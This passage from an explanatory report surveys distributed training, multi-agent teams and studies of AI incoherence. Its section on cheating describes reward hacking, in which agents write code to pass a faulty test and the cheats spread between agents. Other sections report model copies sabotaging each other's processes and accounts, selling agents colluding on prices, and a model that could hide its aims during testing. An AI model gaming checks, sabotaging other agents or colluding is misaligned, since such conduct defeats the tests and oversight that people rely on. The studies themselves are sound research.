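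The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Software splits long sums into pieces, and it may split them differently depending on how many requests the chips are processing together. Someone else's request can therefore change the last digits of a calculation. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may then differ. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing this way, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere.

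The remedy is batch-invariant software, which gives a request exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch. This usually requires adding numbers in a fixed order, which can be slower. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found a substantial loss of speed and observed that developers mostly used such methods for debugging and verification. DeepSeek, however, built batch-invariant software for V4 and reported that its matrix multiplication was at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases. *CoRun* (2026) takes a simpler approach by padding batches to repeatable sizes. Most of the existing fast software can then be kept, because much of it already gives a request the same output wherever it sits in a batch of fixed size.

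This matters when distant copies rely on reaching the same decision without communicating. If two plans are equally good, rounding differences can lead copies in Frankfurt and Singapore to choose different ones, even when both have the same information. Batch-invariant software would remove that risk if both sites also used matching hardware and settings.

### Different routes in training and use

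Rounding can also change which experts process a token. This causes particular trouble in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One program usually runs the model to write the answers, and another updates its parameters. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes such training software, explains that small numerical differences between the two programs can change the choice of experts separately for each token in each layer. The second program may then adjust experts that were not used to write the answer. Researchers have found that this can make training collapse.

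One fix, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), is to record which experts processed each token and use the same ones during the update. Miles stores each choice as a four-byte number. For a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers and six experts per token, the record for a 10,000-token answer takes up about 15 megabytes.

The same text can also take a new route after an update changes the parameters. Replaying the old route keeps training stable, but *PR2* (2026) points out that it may keep the experts the updated router would choose from learning from that answer. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that replay may introduce bias, because training then improves a slightly different network from the one people will use.

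A mismatch can even be useful. When V4's loss suddenly jumped during its main training, DeepSeek's software returned to a slightly earlier point and temporarily used an older version of the network to pick the experts. This stopped the jumps, although training took about 20% longer while the method was on, and DeepSeek does not fully understand why it works. Evidently, the parts of a network can learn together even when some are less up to date than others.

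### Training one network at distant sites

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips hold identical copies of a model and process different data. After every step, they average the changes each group computed from its data, so the copies stay identical. If the groups are far apart, sending these changes can take longer than computing them.

Suppose sites in Frankfurt and Singapore train a model with 100 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, an update is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second. The 50-millisecond message delay hardly matters. If each step takes ten seconds to compute and the sites wait for every update, they spend more than half their time waiting. If they exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the transfer time averages 0.032 seconds a step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates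 that training a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections by the ordinary method would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that exchanges updates rarely. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes it, each site trains its own copy for H steps and then compares the result with the shared starting point. With M sites, the average change is

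Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old is the set of parameters they all started from and θ_m is the set that site m has reached. If a parameter starts at 1.0 and moves to 0.8 in Frankfurt and 0.9 in Singapore, Δ is 0.15. Simple averaging would set it to 0.85 at both sites. DiLoCo also takes account of the direction of earlier updates, which gives better results than averaging alone. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the link never has to carry the whole update at once.

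*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Google researchers (April 2026), goes further. Each site sends parts of the model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for sites that have failed or fallen behind. The paper compares this to the CAP theorem, since ordinary training keeps every copy of the model identical and has to stop when a part fails, while Decoupled DiLoCo lets the copies differ and continues. In a test that simulated the failures expected with 1.2 million chips, eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for an ordinary system that could drop failed chips.

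Quality fell slightly. The next table gives average test scores without simulated failures, when eight groups synchronized each part of the model every 24 steps.

| Model and training data | Method | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Ordinary | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| | Decoupled DiLoCo | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion parameters in use, 170 billion tokens | Ordinary | 68.4 | 54.9 |
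| | Decoupled DiLoCo | 67.9 | 55.1 |

The mixture-of-experts result is more surprising, because each group could balance the load on its experts only within its own data. Results were also comparable for an ordinary model with 9 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched one trained in a single data centre.

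Another experiment, which used a 2-billion-parameter model and chips of different speeds, shows that the groups depend on each other's updates. When the central program merged updates as soon as any one group sent an update, it often had only one group's work to merge. The average image score fell to 25.7, compared with 37.6 when the program waited for all eight groups. Adding a short wait, which let more groups send their updates in time, raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

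### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters across sites that belonged to different owners. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. They used SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the parameters. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the 64 take 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072, about 146 times as many. Each site keeps most of what it did not send and adds it to its next update.

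Participants earned rewards for contributing, which gave them a reason to cheat by copying someone else's work. A checking program measured how much each participant's update reduced the model's loss. If the update reduced the loss more on random data than on the data assigned to that participant, the participant got a negative score. The shared loss made it possible to check the work of people who had no other reason to trust one another.

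Covenant-72B averaged 69.6 over seven tests. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a single computing cluster, averaged 69.3, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B, averaged 71.3. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distance. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat old-fashioned by 2026.

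| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Steps between updates | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 30 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | about 10 | 82% |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but trained on only a thousandth as many tokens. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents it as a test of the system, not as a finished model. Unlike Covenant-72B, it was divided so that each of three copies ran on 16 separate chips in five American data centres, with a few layers on each chip. The data passing between chips was compressed 64-fold. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, which is possible because a chip can work on other batches while it waits for data. But a person waiting for an answer would have to wait through the delay between chips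 for every token. 0G, a company that promotes a rival method, reports a test with 107 billion parameters in 2025, so Orion-100B may not be the largest model of this kind.

Cruz states that DiLoCo remains stable with up to 500 steps between updates, but the best evidence on quality comes from much shorter gaps. At 24 steps, sending the 100-billion-parameter update from the earlier example would take an average of 0.67 seconds a step, which is still small compared with ten seconds of computing. A much larger model would need faster links or compression. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* discusses a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters. Its update would be 144 terabytes and take 3.2 hours to send at 100 gigabits a second. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, expects training runs spread over the internet to keep growing but probably never to use more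 computing power than centralized ones.

Sites that communicate rarely can therefore build one model if they share a loss and regularly return to the same parameters. Most of their work can still be combined when it arrives late, as in the archive search but unlike spending from a shared budget. The closest comparisons cover models of up to about 12 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B extends the evidence to 72 billion with weaker controls. These studies measure how well the finished model performs on tests, not whether it makes consistent choices. They also cover copies that training keeps bringing back together, whereas agents that run on the finished model each have their own context and may have no such correction.

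## Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, receives the result, adds both to its context (the text it works from) and chooses again. A multi-agent system divides one task among several such agents. They may all run on the same model with the same parameters, but each has its own context, and information that one agent finds affects another only after it enters that other agent's context.

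### How agents share what they know

In some teams, a lead agent splits up the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. In others, the agents write to each other directly. Either kind may also have shared files that any member can read and change.

Team members usually share much less than they know. For example, an agent in Frankfurt might read 50,000 tokens of company accounts and send an agent in Singapore a 500-token summary, which is 1% of the length. The Frankfurt agent has to choose what to include without having seen what the Singapore agent has read. Ao and colleagues proved that an ideal central decider with everything both agents have read would do at least as well as the team. A real team therefore needs some practical advantage, such as working on several parts of a task at once or giving each agent less to keep track of.

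Language-model agents on different continents have only slightly more trouble sharing what they know than agents in the same rack, because signal delay is rarely the problem. At 20 milliseconds a token, an agent takes ten seconds to write a 500-token summary, which then takes 50 milliseconds to reach Singapore.

### Four layouts compared with a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layout and a set of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks. Every configuration had the same tools and instructions and a matched token budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A team's messages therefore used up tokens that a single agent could put towards the task.

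| Layout | How it works | Turns per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | All agents debate with each other in rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | A lead agent hands out work and checks the results | 27.7 | 46.3% |
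| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus some direct messages between the others | 44.3 | 45.2% |

On average, three of the four layouts did about as well as one agent and the fourth did worse, but results varied widely between tasks. The next table gives the percentage change relative to a single agent, so +80.8% means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralized team |
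|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

A financial question is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations. The planning task, which is set in the game Minecraft, is harder to split up this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the supplies and a third do the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and the agents' messages used up tokens they needed for planning.

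Larger teams spend more of their budget on talking. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the number of agents n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, the formula gives about 157 turns, though this is an extrapolation because the formula is based on small teams. If the budget stayed at 4,800 tokens, each turn would have about 31 tokens, compared with 667 for a single agent. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one weaker model did best with seven, while decentralized teams of a stronger model did best with fewer.

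Kim and colleagues also report that teams of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central checker limited this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The amplification measure also did not significantly predict success by itself in the paper's statistical model.

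According to that model, adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent completes more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the lower half of the table, although decentralized teams did gain 5.6% on office work. It is also plausible, because a strong agent leaves less for the others to correct. But there were only six sets of tasks, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results from the same set, they described the pattern as a direction in the data, not a confirmed effect.

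The model predicts only about 37% of the variation in success across configurations it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A version using only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model picked the best layout for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but it predicted success rates poorly on an unfamiliar kind of task. It is therefore more useful for choosing a layout than for forecasting a team's performance. The language models behind it date from 2025 or earlier.

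### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which such teams fail, in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Kim and colleagues, who adapted this classification, found that a lead agent reduced the rate of one common error, forgetting something the work had already established, from 16–25% to about 8%. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Hybrid teams have a second route for messages, which apparently gave the agents more opportunities to misunderstand each other.

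Agents can also fail to mention what only they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Suppose candidate A has three strengths that all four agents know about, and candidate B has four strengths, each known to only one agent. Every agent sees three reasons for A and one for B, but together they have four reasons for B. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of agents running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, did so in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running the other models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than chance.

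This is close to a direct measurement of the gap between a team and a centrally representable system. The agents in each group ran on the same model, had the same goal and could share their facts, yet most groups did not act on their combined information. A better discussion would have fixed this, so those groups were not jointly optimal either.

In another test, Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents on two older models often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned those changes, and this got worse as teams grew. Agents on some newer models got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. A team can avoid conflict this way, but it gives up the benefits of working together. Only agents on the most recent model, Sonnet 5, shared files and also got their changes accepted.

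### When one agent can replace the team

If every agent can see everything the others have seen and written, there may be little point in having several. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, converted teams into single agents by rewriting each member's role as a skill, a set of instructions that the agent can choose to follow. A single agent can replace a team exactly if the team's members can take turns without losing information, have no private information, and all run on the same model. Teams whose members have opposing aims or need to work independently do not qualify.

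One of the teams solved school mathematics problems with three agents, which split up the problem, solved it and checked the answer. A single agent that replaced the team did all three in one response. It used 616 tokens on average, compared with the team's 1,407, and its accuracy was 92%, compared with 94%. Over three kinds of task, the single agents used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long, with about the same accuracy. However, the tasks were short, and the model, GPT-4o-mini, was small and old by 2026. The programming test checked only the code's syntax, so the perfect scores there are weak evidence that the code worked.

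Li tested collections of 5 to 200 skills and found that a single agent chose the right skill reliably up to a certain collection size, beyond which its accuracy fell sharply. Skills with similar descriptions made this worse, and sorting skills into categories helped. So dividing work among agents can still be useful when one agent would have too many skills to choose from. A team that meets Li's three conditions is a single decision maker whose work is split into pieces, but a team whose members have private information faces the team decision problem.

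### When more messages make a team more wrong

Exchanging information more often can also leave a team confident in a mistake. Suppose an agent in Frankfurt has weak evidence that a supplier is unreliable and puts the odds at 2 to 1. It tells an agent in Singapore, which has no evidence of its own and adopts the same odds. If Singapore reports those odds back and Frankfurt treats the report as new evidence, Frankfurt doubles its odds to 4 to 1. Two more messages take Singapore to 8 to 1 and Frankfurt to 32 to 1, although neither has learned anything new.

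*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar effect in a simulated search. Four agents looked for a target on a grid of 2,500 squares. Each could see only nearby squares, kept an estimate of how likely every square was to hold the target, and moved towards the most likely one. Agents gave more weight to messages from confident senders. A search succeeded if at least two agents reached the target within 200 steps. A failed search counted as herding if the agents' beliefs were nearly identical at the end.

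| What each agent sends | Messages per search | Successful searches | Failures with herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40% | – |
| Its best guess, at every step | 1,856 | 39% | 96% |
| Its five likeliest squares, at every step | 1,537 | 64% | 99% |
| Its five likeliest squares, only after its certainty has changed enough | 19 | 73% | 6% |

Sending probabilities worked better than sending a conclusion, but when agents sent them constantly, almost every failure was shared. An agent that was confident and wrong made the others more confident, and their messages then strengthened its belief. The last rule broke this loop because an agent with nothing new to report sent no messages.

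These agents were simple programs, not language models, so the percentages do not apply to language models. But the same mechanism could appear in any team that loses track of where its evidence came from. If five agents in such a team report the same conclusion, an outsider can't tell from their agreement whether they have five pieces of evidence for it or only one.

### How cheating spread between agents

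Behaviour, like beliefs, can spread through a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed the plan for each in advance. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish.

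When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

A teammate's cheat could have this effect because it seems to permit cheating or because it shows how to cheat. The experiments support both explanations. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with an added line stating that an audit had reversed its acceptance, the share that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents also cheated without teammates, as 30 of 68 lone agents did when told only that code passing the tests would be accepted.

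Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference may be partly because some problems are easier to cheat on than others, so the experiments that changed a single label are better evidence of causation.

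Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Several other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported a faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. A team can therefore behave very differently from its members working alone, but how differently depends on the model.

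### Acting alike without sharing a goal

Cheating can spread from agent to agent without the network acquiring a lasting goal. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so they had picked up only a way of dealing with the first. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect was lost without the earlier conversation.

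Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly distinguishes agents that pursue one harmful goal in every context from agents that go wrong together in a particular context. He argues that the second kind can also be dangerous, since one bad influence in a shared environment could affect many agents at once.

Agents built on the same model often act alike simply because they respond to similar situations in similar ways. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their shared code the same name. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that chose between two meaningless options and converged without any reward for agreeing.

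Agents that share a goal can fail to achieve it because they act alike. The best plan for the spare machine gives the two offices different rules, and two copies that both claim the machine whenever they have a job will sometimes collide. Something similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all sent requests as fast as they could. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

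Identical models can also have conflicting goals. Anthropic assigned three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own software. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. The copies had the same parameters and similar habits, but their instructions gave them different goals.

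Agents can also cooperate successfully without sharing a goal. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each aiming only for its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched each other's public prices and matched them to the penny. Each would presumably have undercut the others if it had expected to earn more that way, even though an observer might have taken them for branches of one company.

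A better sign of a shared goal is that agents act differently when the goal requires it and keep pursuing that goal when their circumstances change. Vaid's second problem is a small test of this, and the network's apparent goal did not persist.

### The largest teams of 2026

Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. It divided them into planners, workers and judges, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Willison, the planners created tasks, the workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor had first tried a team of equals, which failed. ZenML attributes the failure to agents that avoided risky work and to locks, which let only one agent change something at a time and held up the others. The team with planners wrote more than a million lines of code in a week. *Towards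 self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes a system of many thousands of agents that ran continuously for a week and made most of the changes to the browser.

Programming is hard to divide among agents because one change can break work elsewhere. Cursor found that agents avoided changing central parts of a program even when it was necessary, so it let them break things on purpose. An agent that does so leaves a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old design then no longer compiles into a working program, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt their work. Nobody has to work out beforehand which agents need to know about the change. Cursor still calls coordination a hard problem, and its long-running teams needed regular fresh starts to stop them from drifting off course.

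Teams of similar size have worked on mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had written the first complete formal proof two months earlier. ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or between eight and nine a second. People set the overall goals and changed the direction once.

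Formal proofs suit large teams because a computer can check each step. Once the computer has accepted an intermediate result, nothing another agent proves can overturn it, so agents can add results in any order. This makes the work monotonic, like the search of the archive. The agents still have to coordinate to avoid proving the same thing twice, but if they fail to, they only waste effort.

A reliable check also lets agents use each other's work without trusting each other. But in Vaid's experiments, most of the team copied a cheat after it passed a faulty check. An error in a check matters more when a team relies heavily on that one check.

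### Offering one trade to several members

A finished browser or proof shows that a team can complete a large job, but not that its members value things alike. In none of the experiments described above were different members of a team offered the same trade, which is the most direct way to test whether a trader could exploit the team.

Such a test could be modelled on the two offices with different prices. Ten agents share a bank account and a stock of computing hours, which they can transfer among themselves for free. Each receives its own list of jobs, with the payment for each job and the hours it needs. Before the test starts, the experimenter defines the team's score as the money in the account at the end, so that no one can later explain away a loss as something the team wanted.

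A trader then asks each agent separately for the lowest price at which it would sell an hour and the highest at which it would buy one. Whenever one agent's selling price is below another's buying price, the trader buys from the first and sells to the second. Each pair of trades leaves the team with as many hours as before, so its loss is

L = Σ (price the team paid − price the team received)

added up over all the pairs. The trader must know nothing except the agents' own answers, so that the team does not lose merely to someone better informed.

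The same trades under different conditions would help to identify the cause of a loss.

| Condition | What a loss would point to |
|---|---|
| Same goal, no messages before trading | Information that the agents could not share |
| Same goal, enough time for messages | Information that they could have shared but did not use |
| Each agent rewarded for its own jobs, enough time for messages | Conflicting goals, if the loss is larger than with a shared goal |
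| One agent with every job list, asked in separate runs | Random variation in the model's answers |

The last condition matters because a single model may give different prices when someone asks it twice. If its answers vary with a standard deviation of five cents, a trader who buys at the lower of two answers and sells at the higher makes 5.6 cents on average. A team that loses six cents an hour would then be only slightly less consistent than a single agent.

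The experimenter should also record the final score, because a team could reduce L to zero by refusing every trade and still leave its hours with agents that had no good use for them. The experimenter could measure that waste by comparing the team's score with that of a single agent that had all the job lists.

A second version could divide the choices of Gustafsson's professor among three agents. The first is offered a swap of contract A for C, the second C for B, and the third B for A, each for a fee of $20. If all three accept, the team loses as much as the professor did, although each agent has seen only one swap.

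Running the test with 2, 10 and 100 agents would also show whether losses per agent level off as a team grows, as they do in the earlier calculation for 100 sites. Anthropic's groups often failed to use facts that only one member knew, so many teams would probably lose money even with time to compare prices. Telling the agents to post every price in a shared file might remove most of the loss, at least if they had the same goal.

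## Whether more capable systems behave more consistently

If all the members of a team put nearly the same value on everything, a trader could make little profit by buying from one and selling to another, even if the members never compared prices. Some researchers expect AI systems to become this consistent as they become more capable, while others expect the opposite. The two sides have measured different things, and most of their experiments test one model at a time.

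### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both made a list and ranked.) The coherence group was told to consider how well a single utility function explains an entry's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entry avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell anyone his hypothesis.

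In a survey by Sohl-Dickstein, people ranked living creatures, organizations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. Within each category, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The rankers agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

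Organizations matter most here because they already act in many places at once. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) criticizes Sohl-Dickstein's later work. A reader's comment on it gives the example of Google, which is more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees but probably less coherent. The reader means that a large company has more activities that are poorly coordinated with one another and could gain more from internal arbitrage. That fits the evidence on company budgets, but the survey adds little to it, for two reasons.

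People can only list organizations they have heard of, which can distort the apparent relationship between capability and coherence. Suppose the two traits are unrelated, and a quarter of all organizations have both, a quarter are only capable, a quarter are only coherent, and a quarter have neither. If those with neither stay obscure, half of the capable organizations on a list will be coherent, but all of the less capable ones will be. The list will then make capable organizations look less coherent, even though the traits are unrelated.

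Complicated behaviour can also look incoherent to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. A thermostat has one obvious goal, while a large company may competently pursue dozens. When the Singapore office leaves a $10 job undone beside an idle machine, it is carrying out part of the best plan available to the two offices, but an observer would probably call this self-defeating.

Comparisons between groups, such as companies and individuals, are even less certain. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether companies might really be smarter or more coherent than individuals, because their internal rules direct many people towards one goal. He suggested that, if so, developers should work on getting many models to cooperate instead of making single models more powerful. But at least one person had ranked every organization above every human in intelligence simply because organizations are made of humans.

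An organization can become much more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein describes an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If a company becomes 1,000 times as capable while that share falls from 90% to 60%, it becomes about 667 times as effective.

### Random and systematic errors

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Then

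error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a model has to give the probability that a statement is true. The statement is true, so the ideal answer is 1. It answers 1 on three runs and 0.2 on a fourth. Its average answer is 0.8, so its bias is 0.2 and its bias² is 0.04. The variance is 0.12, the total error is 0.16 and the incoherence is 0.75. A model that answered 0.6 every time would have the same total error but an incoherence of 0.

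The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs graded by automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one of the safety questions with the most variable answers, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run.

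Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took on every kind of task. Models think longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

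Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all questions. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency (variance).

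Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake, since these would appear as bias.

### Objections to the measure

RobertM objected that incoherence, defined this way, is a share of the error and doesn't reflect the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be over 99.9% incoherent, although its answers would typically be off by only about three percentage points. Such a model could still pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

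In the discussion below RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken model but still thought mostly random error was better, because any bad behaviour would be "less likely to be coherent across time and space". In another reply, the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The current abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier version used "incoherence".

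The reply about time and space applies directly to a system with several sites. If copies in Frankfurt and Singapore make unrelated mistakes, they are unlikely to work together towards the same wrong goal. How much the copies contradict each other, however, depends on the variance, not on its share of the error (the incoherence). The average squared gap between two independent answers is twice the variance, or 0.24 for the model in the example. A better model with no bias and a variance of 0.01 would have the highest possible incoherence, 1, but the average squared gap between its copies' answers would be only 0.02.

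Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also requires a correct answer to compare with, so it cannot easily cover open-ended goals. RobertM added that a model hiding its real aims would behave well during testing. The author replied that such a model would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. That is true of the model's behaviour as a whole, but a test can only record bias that appears during the test.

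Another reader pointed out that a good player often varies its moves on purpose, which the measure would treat as noise. The same applies to copies of a model that divide up work. Two copies that start searching an archive at different points will cover it sooner than two that both start at the beginning, but an experimenter who had fixed one correct starting point would record the difference as variance.

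*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation for the main result. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of how the questions work, whichever model was answering. The experiments do not rule this out, but they do establish that two copies are more likely to disagree when both have reasoned for a long time, which matters for distant copies whatever the cause.

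RobertM argued that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments, contrary to the emphasis of the paper's abstract. The author replied that it rose with intelligence in two of three settings, but one of those was the 2023 survey and the other used the very small networks. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which is fair to both sides.

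### Averaging the answers of several copies

A system with many copies can reduce its variance by averaging their answers. If n copies make independent errors, the variance of the average is the variance of one copy divided by n. With nine copies of the model in the example, the variance falls from 0.12 to about 0.013. The bias² stays at 0.04 because every copy has the same average error, so incoherence drops from 0.75 to 0.25.

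Hägele and colleagues observed this with o4-mini on science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

Averaging works less well if the copies tend to err on the same occasions. Let v be the variance of one copy and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average is then

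v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
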